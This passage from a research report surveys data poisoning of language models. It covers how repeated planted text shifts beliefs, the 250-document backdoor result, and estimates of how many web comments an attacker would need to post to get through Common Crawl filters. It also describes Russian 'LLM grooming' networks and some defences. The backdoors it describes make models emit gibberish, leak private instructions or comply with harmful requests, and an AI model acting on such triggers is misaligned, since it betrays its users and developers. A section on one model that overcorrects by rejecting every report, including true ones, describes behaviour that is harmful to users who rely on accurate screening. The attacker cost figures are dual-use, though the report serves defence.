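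Krestnikov also tried real text, replacing names in Wikipedia paragraphs by one fixed scheme, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, again no better than chance.

These are small models, most of them trained on artificial mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial ones. Applying the results to amplified claims requires a further inference. The year a bridge opened doesn't follow from any rule, so the correct year is no easier to predict than a false one and should be even less protected than a correct sum. A false claim that contradicts many other texts in the corpus might do worse.

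Longer pretraining also does not reliably help a model tell truth from what merely sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 3 on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. The model's performance rose and fell during training, even while its loss and standard test scores looked stable. Across the study's tests as a whole, larger models were steadier, but their performance still fluctuated.

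### Recall follows frequency

If training weighs claims by how often they appear, models should recall common facts better than rare ones. Researchers can check this in models whose training data is public. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, it counted the documents in OLMo's training corpus that mentioned both halves, such as "France" and "Paris". The correlation between the logarithm of that count and the probability of correct recall was weak after 41 billion tokens of training, had reached 0.95 by about 125 billion, and was 0.93 after 1.7 trillion, so the link formed early in training.

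Liu and colleagues also looked for a cut-off that would predict whether the model knew a fact. For English, the best cut-off was 108 documents, which classified 82% of the facts correctly. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts anyway, so always predicting success would have done nearly as well. The model could also recall some facts in other languages even though they were rare, mainly because it had often seen the English version.

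Studies of other models found similar results. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately 38 models recalled more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 models from four families, model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in recall quality. Within a single family, they explained 74% to 94%. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that a small model with a fully public pretraining corpus was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones.

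Mentions of the same person or thing seem to add up even when they use different names. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted how often a person or thing appeared under any name and how often it appeared under the name used in the question. Both counts correlated with accuracy, but the total across all names was the better predictor for questions that used the standard name. A defender who searches for only one spelling of a name may therefore underestimate how much the model has seen about that person or product.

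Frequency also affects whether a model recognises a fact in both directions. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that accepted that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling called Raul Maradona, but not the equivalent statement that Raul has a sibling called Diego. Models did better when the sentence began with the name that was common in the training data, and the difference disappeared when both names were common.

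The most relevant case for poisoning is when texts give different accounts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) studied questions with more than one verified account and used a web corpus to estimate how often each appeared. Greater exposure to the more common account was associated with a higher chance that a model recalled part of the answer, while each standard deviation of exposure to the rarer account was associated with an increase of about 15 percentage points in the chance that it recalled both accounts. If the link is causal, publishing more of the rarer account would make answers more complete than removing some of the more common one would. However, the web corpus was only a stand-in for the models' real training data.

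All of this evidence is correlational. Facts that are repeated often are also more important, appear in more varied contexts and connect to more facts, any of which could make them easier to learn. Researchers can rule out these explanations by planting the text in the training data themselves.

### A planted preference at five model sizes

Graf and colleagues did this for opinions in the brand experiment described in the first section. The 40 planted passages were short question-and-answer pairs, and they compared the probability of an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability of the same answer with the names swapped. The results in the first section were mostly for the largest model, and those for the other four sizes show how the effect depends on repetition.

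Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text, at about 40 tokens per weight, so at the same poison rate a larger model saw each pair more often. The table's repeat counts are estimates that assume 50 tokens per pair. The other columns show the change in preference for the planted brand, in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Weights | Estimated repeats of each pair at 0.001% | Change at 0.001% | Change at 0.01% | Change at 0.1% | Change at 0.1%, after post-training |
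|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 13 | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 30 | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 52 | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 142 | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 260 | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the lowest poison rate, the effect seems to grow with model size, but the number of repeats grows too. The smallest model, at a poison rate of 0.01%, trained on each pair about 130 times, and its preference moved by 9.5 points. The 709-million-weight model, at 0.001%, trained on each pair about 142 times, and its preference moved by 11.1 points. Other models with similar repeat counts differed more. The 150-million-weight model's preference moved by 16 points at roughly 300 repeats, but the largest model's moved by only 11.2 at 260. Even so, a low poison rate may not be safe in a large corpus, where it can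 still mean hundreds of repeats.

The effect also levels off. In the largest model, raising the poison rate from 0.01% to 0.1% increased the estimated repeats from 2,600 to 26,000 but added only 0.3 points, presumably because the model already predicted the planted text well.

Graf and colleagues tried three formats for the planted text: one that looked like a chatbot transcript, one with plain question and answer labels, and one with no labels. Before post-training, all three moved preferences by 17 to 21 points at the highest poison rate. After post-training, the unlabelled text had no measurable effect in the largest model (−0.3 points), while the two labelled formats still moved preferences by 2.2 and 2.6 points. With only 20 test pairs for each of three brand contests, differences this small could easily be noise.

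The design doesn't compare 40 pairs repeated 260 times with about 10,400 different pairs, so it can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of quantity. Whether Citroen is better than Renault also has no correct answer, so experiments on facts are needed to test whether training favours correct answers.

### Overwriting what a model has learned

Developers often update a finished model by continuing its pretraining on newer text. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights on a mixture of true and false statements about facts such as which animal runs fastest. They varied the share of false statements in the mixture and used many styles of text, from encyclopedia entries to social media posts.

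| False share of the new text | Share of false answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

The rate of false answers rose with the share of false training text but stayed below it. The models had already learned many of the correct answers in their original pretraining, which may have held the figures down. At most levels, a quarter to a third of outputs matched neither the true nor the false answer. Prior knowledge didn't protect the best-known facts, though, since concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones.

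A model's preference often stayed level over many checkpoints and then switched suddenly. When all the new text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens. Someone testing a model during an update could therefore find nothing wrong shortly before its answer changes. Real updates should be much milder, because Churina and colleagues trained only on versions of the test items, with no ordinary text to dilute them.

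Training a model to prefer a false answer also doesn't mean that it will use that answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per fact, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a second test, the models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group of cities, and a fixed rule turned the answers into a choice among eight cities. The rule selected the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did after matched training on true statements. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on this test fell by 26.4 points, but choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3, so most of its new errors were other cities.

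A more realistic test used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had said that 183 people faced legal action, 24 of whom had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 misleading passages, which made up 1.76% of the tokens, and prompted it to summarise or comment on the fires. Of its 36 answers, 15 included the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson. The answers often repeated the arson story without the false number, so checking only for the number would have missed most of what the model had learned.

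In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights learned from a simulated news stream. It absorbed 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every copy, and 83% when it accepted each claim only once. The gap was small, but the training procedure kept replaying accepted claims, so the model made many passes even over claims it had accepted only once. The number of copies should matter much more in ordinary pretraining, where a single copy may get a single pass.

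### Whether a finished model can discount copies it reads

A finished model might be able to recognise copies side by side in a prompt, where its weights are fixed, all the reports are in view, and the text can state where they came from. In pretraining, the copies usually arrive in separate batches, and each one changes the weights before the model processes the next. A model's failure to recognise copies in a prompt is therefore not evidence about what training does, and a model that recognises them there would still learn from them at full weight if they were in its training data. The prompt experiments still matter because developers may use models to screen training data, and because chatbots read copied pages when they search the web.

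Metales and colleagues asked four models to judge claims about invented people, so the models could not check the claims against anything they had learned. The models saw one or more reports of each claim, attributed to invented news outlets. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model judged true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
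|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14 billion weights) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two small models treated three identical reprints as strong confirmation, and the note about the shared source made no significant difference. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. The longer prompt doesn't explain the drop in phi4, because it still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports.

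Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. Counting the copies as one source should have returned it to its rate for a single report, 0.64. Instead it rejected every claim, including all the true ones about invented people. A developer who used it to screen news could block accurate stories just by labelling them as agency copy.

Prior knowledge gave some protection. When the false claims contradicted facts that models are likely to know, phi4 accepted 7% of them with no report and 24% with three copies of a report. It accepted genuine updates to such facts about as rarely.

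Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether repetition can outweigh a trusted source. They gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people, places and products. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models usually preferred the government's answer. When the researchers repeated the social media table, all 13 models preferred that table's answer instead, even when both copies named the same user.

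In a further comparison, repeating a table moved the models' preferences much more than adding a second supporter did. On a scale where 100 would be a complete shift in probability, two identical tables from different users moved the models' average preference 33.9 points from the unrepeated case, and two from the same user moved it 30.0. A single table that named both users moved it only 6.2.

Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preferences. Additional training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without the repeated table. In a comparison between a government source and an unnamed one, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2% and kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government source. They tested only multiple-choice answers about invented facts,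 so the method may not work for screening web pages.

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and results for later ones are mixed. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a report with statistically impossible figures. The models could often identify the flaw when they reviewed the report alone, but when they had to weigh it against three other sources, the impossible figures still added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. Prompting the models to check the statistics made some of them more sceptical of both impossible and valid figures.

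*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) measured how much models' choices changed depending on whether reports rested on separate observations or a shared one. The choices of GPT-5.4 moved by 70.2 percentage points and those of Claude Opus 4.7 by 55.0, but those of the newer GPT-6 Sol moved by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol relied on the sources' track records instead, and swapping those completely reversed its choices. The disputed cases had no single right answer, so its small response to independence isn't necessarily a mistake, but it does mean we can't assume that a newer model will give copies less weight.

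*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models more readily adopt a false report when it matches an error they were already inclined to make. Repeating a false claim in pretraining data could therefore make a model more likely to adopt that claim from a page it retrieves later, though the study did not test this.

The most recent evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Each prompt contained six reports from two sources and stated how reliable the reports were and how much reports from the same source depended on one another. This let the researchers calculate the exact probability a careful reader should reach. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, and one if the reports always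 agree.

The researchers then told the models to count each source once. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule almost exactly in all 744 cases with unrelated errors, and their answers got worse because the rule discarded real evidence. The instruction made Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were pure copies. The strongest current models can thus apply a rule about copies precisely, but someone has to choose the right rule and tell them which reports share a source. Web pages in a training corpus rarely include that information, so a developer who wants a model to screen them first has to work out which pages share a source.

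## How much planted text reaches training data

To judge whether planted text threatens a training run, a defender needs to know how much of it a model must see before its behaviour changes, and what fraction of the text an attacker posts gets through crawling and filtering (the survival rate). Dividing the amount needed by the survival rate gives the amount an attacker would have to post. Both numbers are uncertain, and researchers have usually measured them in separate studies.

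### How much poison a backdoor needs

Early experiments on pretraining measured poison as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and let a simulated attacker supply 0.1% of them, or 100 million tokens. They tested four attacks. Three were backdoors, meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat its private instructions or comply with a harmful request when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The fourth needed no trigger and was meant to make the model favour one product over another, or a false claim over a true one, for every user who asked.

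Three of the four effects were still measurable after post-training on clean data. Safety training overrode the fourth, the harmful-request backdoor. The team also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower poison rates. It was about as strong at 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it persisted at 0.001%, or one million tokens.

Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage always meant the same amount of planted text, and the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, an attacker would need to plant 59 million tokens if the text has to make up 0.001% of the data, but only one million if the amount is what matters.

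Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the study by Anthropic and its partners that earlier sections mention. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

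Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and a rise of 50 was enough to indicate noticeably worse writing.

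The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but succeeded at every size with 250, where perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, a share more than twenty times smaller. Results were most similar across model sizes with 500 documents. Charts published by Anthropic show that, with 250 documents, the smallest model learned the backdoor later and less strongly than the others.

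A second set of experiments continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Poisoned examples were less effective when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the pattern. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their percentage of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

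Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. Every prompt contained the same trigger, a user's name. The trained model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists without the trigger, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name. The clean lists probably gave the model a contrast that let it link the behaviour to the trigger. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the experiments covered only fine-tuning, but a developer who tests suspicious examples without the clean data could wrongly conclude that they are harmless.

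The 250-document result covers only a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion weights, before post-training. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Simulated post-training on 2,000 German questions answered in English almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-weight model.

But developers can't always count on post-training to do this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a different backdoor at 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, and it survived clean post-training. The backdoor was stronger in larger models. In the largest, with 4 billion weights, it was still measurable at a poison rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the 250-document attack. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, every model trained on the same amount of text, so the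 result doesn't show whether the count or the percentage matters.

### Whether a fixed count can change a belief

A trigger phrase has an advantage over an ordinary claim because nothing else in the corpus contradicts it. In the previous section, the probability of a false answer was a/(a + b), where a is the number of false texts and b is the number of correct ones. If the trigger appears only in poisoned documents, b is zero, and adding clean text doesn't change the probability.

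When other people write about a claim, the number of correct documents about it grows with the corpus. If an attacker plants 250 false documents in a corpus with 100 correct ones, the best prediction gives the false answer a probability of 71%. In a corpus 20 times as large, with 2,000 correct documents, the same 250 false documents give it a probability of only 11%, and the attacker would need 5,000 to get back to 71%. A fixed number of planted documents should therefore be enough only for subjects that hardly anyone else writes about, such as a new product or an obscure person.

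The evidence on whether a larger corpus dilutes planted text is mixed. In *Hubble*, the same number of copies left a weaker memory in a corpus five times as large, even though the inserted passages faced no obvious competing claims. Competition therefore can't be the whole explanation for dilution. In the brand experiment, however, similar repeat counts had similar effects on two models, even though the larger one had trained on 11 times as much text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may have offset the dilution. Direct comparisons of those brands may also be rare on the web, so the planted text may have had little competition.

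More documents don't always produce much more belief, either. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on a model with 8 billion weights that was fine-tuned on 40 false facts. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. None of these experiments tests a disputed claim in pretraining while varying corpus size and the number of planted documents separately, so the figure of 250 shouldn't serve as a threshold for beliefs.

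### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting documents into a training set than by the number they could write. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined two ways of getting them in, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

The first involved image datasets that consisted of captions and web addresses. Anyone who downloaded such a dataset got whatever was at those addresses at the time. Some of the domain names had expired, so a new owner could have replaced the images. For $60, the team could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two popular datasets. They bought a few of the domains, served no images from them and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no signs in two datasets that someone had already done this.

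The second route for planted text was Wikipedia. Developers usually train on its periodic snapshots, which can preserve a malicious edit even if editors remove it minutes later. Using only public edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They expected rate limits and account bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

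Zhang and colleagues multiplied the English estimate of 6.5% by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of an earlier Olmo corpus, which gives just under 0.3% of the training data. Newer corpora contain much more text from elsewhere. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since documents differ in length, but an attacker using Wikipedia alone could now poison a much smaller share of the data.

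Both routes have workable defences. A dataset's maintainer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, so that downloaders can reject any file that has changed. Six of the datasets adopted this, but the check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding a snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%.

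Common Crawl is harder to protect. It has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to review changes, and legitimate web pages can change completely between visits.

### From a web comment to a corpus

Graf and colleagues studied a route into Common Crawl that doesn't require owning a website, which is posting comments on other people's pages. Their method, called HalfLife, estimates the chance that such a comment ends up in a training corpus by multiplying three shares:

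P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

Each share applies only to pages that got through the stage before.

For the first share, they scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment systems on 3.4%. For the second, they took saved copies of pages, replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text-extraction tool used for Olmo 3. The tool kept 71.9% of the planted comments. For the third, they applied the Olmo 3 filters. Rules on things like length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the filters kept 5.5% of the pages.

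The table follows a million crawled pages through the process.

| Stage | Share kept | Pages left per million |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall chance is about 0.13%, although Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction. They note that this is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison shows how much of the web is open to comments, but an attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach 0.13%. The percentages also aren't directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and 0.067% is a share of the documents left after filtering. Filtering removes most pages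 without comments, so poisoned pages could make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus.

Whether a comment gets through the filters depends mostly on the page around it. A filter that scores whole documents is unlikely to reject a good article because of one short paragraph at the bottom. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds in response to the filters' results, but this didn't significantly improve survival.

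The share of pages with comments is the least certain of the three. Graf and colleagues separately count 372,883 pages with comments, more than twice the number of pages they scanned for the main estimate, so the two counts can't come from the same sample. Only 23% of those 372,883 pages let visitors post without an account. If the attacker could use only that 23%, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%.

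The estimate also leaves out some obstacles. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, because doing so could have harmed the sites and their users. They confirmed on a private test site that a posted comment appears in the saved page and the extracted text, but this test doesn't show how often spam filters or moderators would remove such comments. The estimate starts with pages Common Crawl had already saved, so it assumes the crawler will return after the comment is posted.

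The estimate also relies on filters from a single open pipeline, and commercial developers may crawl and filter differently. The English-language filters alone removed about 60% of the pages that reached them. Without those filters, and with everything else unchanged, the overall chance would be about 0.33%, so developers of multilingual models may be more exposed. In a language with little text online, a given number of planted comments would also make up a larger share of the corpus.

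### What an attacker would have to post

At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 crawled pages to get 250 poisoned pages into a corpus, but could skip the 96.6% that have no comments. On pages that accept comments, the chance of survival is about 4% (71.9% × 5.5%), so about 6,300 comments would be enough.

But 250 comments contain much less text than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, while those documents averaged 1,680. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents but not their length, so it isn't clear whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters. The table covers both possibilities, along with the lowest poison rate for the largest model in the brand experiment.

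| Target | Comments that must survive | Comments posted | Crawled pages attempted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, matching 250 documents | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Backdoor, matching 420,000 tokens | 8,400 | 210,000 | 6.5 million |
| Brand preference, matching 520,000 tokens | 10,400 | 260,000 | 8 million |

The last row is for a corpus of 52 billion tokens. If shifting a belief takes a fixed amount of planted text, about 260,000 comments would also be enough for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. If it takes a fixed share of the corpus, the attacker would have to post about 30 million. Which of these is true is still an open question, and better measurements of how much planted text survives can't settle it.

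These figures also assume that planted comments work as well as the text used in the training experiments. Many of the comments would appear on pages about unrelated subjects, and no one in these studies ran pages with planted comments through the whole pipeline and then trained a model on the result.

### Why deduplication missed the comments

Graf and colleagues also ran a deduplication step that compares whole documents, but it didn't change how much planted text survived, because repeating a comment on different pages doesn't create duplicate documents. Suppose the same 38-word comment appears under two unrelated 1,000-word articles. The pages are not identical, so an exact-copy check keeps both. The shared wording makes up less than 4% of each page, which is far too little for a near-copy check to count as a match. If the comment appears under 250 such articles, all 250 copies stay in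 the corpus.

All the copies of the comment still add up in training. Deduplication that looks for repeated passages inside documents could find them, but only if the copies are identical and long enough.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poison. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

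| Planted text | What had to survive | Share of documents where it did |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A question repeated after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the text that depended on exact or unnatural strings, including the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues used. It kept about two thirds of the brand claims, since a good paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. In the harmful-answer test, the content survived in 70% of documents, though the trigger usually didn't.

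Rewriting may make amplification harder to defend against. If 250 pages contain the same comment, paraphrasing each page separately turns exact copies into reworded ones, which are harder to find. As an earlier section explained, reworded copies may also be better than exact ones at teaching a large model a claim it can use. A developer who rewrites pages should therefore look for repeated passages first.

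### Why advertisements fail as a route

Online advertising also lets outsiders put text on thousands of websites, but Graf and colleagues found that advertisements almost never reach the text a crawler extracts. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. About 93% were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. They found no text advertisements.

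The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the ad slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate embedded page whose contents the browser keeps apart from the main one. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was automatic topic links and stray code, none of it written by an advertiser. The study covered only ads that networks place automatically. It excluded sponsored articles, which appear in a page's main text but need the site owner's approval.

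### Reducing the survival rate

The HalfLife estimate multiplies three shares, so cutting any one of them cuts the total in proportion. The most direct measure Graf and colleagues propose is comment-aware extraction, in which the developer separates visitors' comments from the main text before filtering. The developer can then discard the comments or apply stricter filters to them. Discarding them would bring the survival rate for this route close to zero, as long as the software recognised every comment section, but it would also lose useful text, since answers and corrections often appear in comments. Scoring comments separately would keep more of that text and would stop a bad comment from passing the quality classifier because it appears with a good article.

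Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where people can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls of a page to flag new comments. A comment being new proves little by itself, but the same claim appearing on many unrelated pages between two crawls would strongly suggest a campaign.

Website owners can reduce the number of pages open to attack by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments. WordPress, a publishing system, runs 85% of the pages with comments in the separate count, so a change to its default settings could protect many pages.

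Graf and colleagues didn't test any of these measures, but developers can use their public code to estimate how much planted text survives their own pipelines with and without them. To measure how much poison is needed, Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs at several poison rates and check which ones remain after post-training. To run a similar test for beliefs, developers could plant invented claims about invented subjects, both with and without texts that contradict them.

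## What propaganda networks have achieved

The previous section's estimates concern simulated attacks. The best-documented real campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites with no connection to the Russian newspaper of that name. Chatbots sometimes cite its articles, so the network has reached some of the search results they use. No one yet knows whether it has also changed any model's weights.

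### Size and sources

The most detailed description comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted 97 sites across 182 domains and subdomains. A year earlier, French government investigators had described five. Most sites target a country, while others target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a leader such as Emmanuel Macron.

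The sites publish nothing original. Software copies articles from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them and posts them across the network. Most sites also offer an English version, so one English article can appear at dozens of addresses. The project found identical English pages on the sites for North Korea and Syria.

The most quoted statistic about the network, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, an average of 213 each, and scaled that up to 97 sites and a full year. One Serbian-language site produced more than half of the sampled articles, and excluding it would lower the estimate to about two million. But the sample did not include the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

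Other organisations soon treated the estimate as a firmer finding. In NewsGuard's audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) gave 3.6 million as the number of articles in 2024 and wrote that AI systems' outputs now incorporated them. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab repeated this in *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), crediting NewsGuard with finding that AI tools had incorporated millions of the network's records. NewsGuard had tested chatbots on 15 stories, a test that can't show how many articles any system took in.

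Output may have fallen since, at least in German. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the German broadcaster NDR found that the German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

Article counts also overstate how much the network could affect training. A pipeline like Olmo 3's should keep only one copy of an English article posted at 30 web addresses. It would also discard the versions in other languages, although a multilingual pipeline might keep every translation.

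### Signs that machines are the audience

The American Sunlight Project argued that the sites were poorly suited to human readers. They had no search function, scrolling often failed, and photographs overlapped. An article in Chinese spelled BRICS as "BRIKS", a sign of automatic translation from Russian. The site for the United States received 955 visits in December 2024, which lasted 29 seconds on average. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. Yet the sites used search engine optimisation, which helps crawlers find and rank pages.

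The project concluded that the most likely audience was software, including the programs that gather training data, and called the technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). People have since used the term for attempts to influence either training data or the search results that chatbots read, so researchers who disagree about grooming may be talking about different things.

The project proposed two other motives that could coexist with grooming. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources keep seeing the same stories, or to make a story more believable by publishing it in several places. One would also expect bad design and few readers from a cheap automated operation that nobody supervises closely.

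The timing is limited evidence that the network was built to influence chatbots. The project dated the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But Centrum.cz reports that the network's founder, a web developer with experience in search optimisation, launched 41 domains between April and December 2022, mostly before chatbots were an obvious target. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, gave a more direct sign of intent. Sadeghi and Blachez quote him telling a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "actually change worldwide AI". Dougan's role in the network is unclear.

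### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked files from another Russian operation explicitly mention AI. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, reviews 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and describe a plan called Project 2026 to build reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks in several languages.

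One proposal, dated less than two months before Armenia's election in June 2026, was to clone Wikipedia for the country and insert Russia-friendly narratives into the most-read pages. Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, which their hosting company had recently suspended. According to a planning document for Germany, the project had created 200,000 web pages. The document's monthly targets were to edit 100 articles for search engines and use edited articles to "train" six AI platforms.

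According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of Bloomberg's report, *Россия хочет запустить сеть фейковых "Википедий", преследуя две цели*, most of the files lack the agency's logo, but European officials and disinformation researchers judged them genuine from their content and style. Bloomberg also confirmed that 42 sites shown in the screenshots existed, nearly all at a single Russian IP address.

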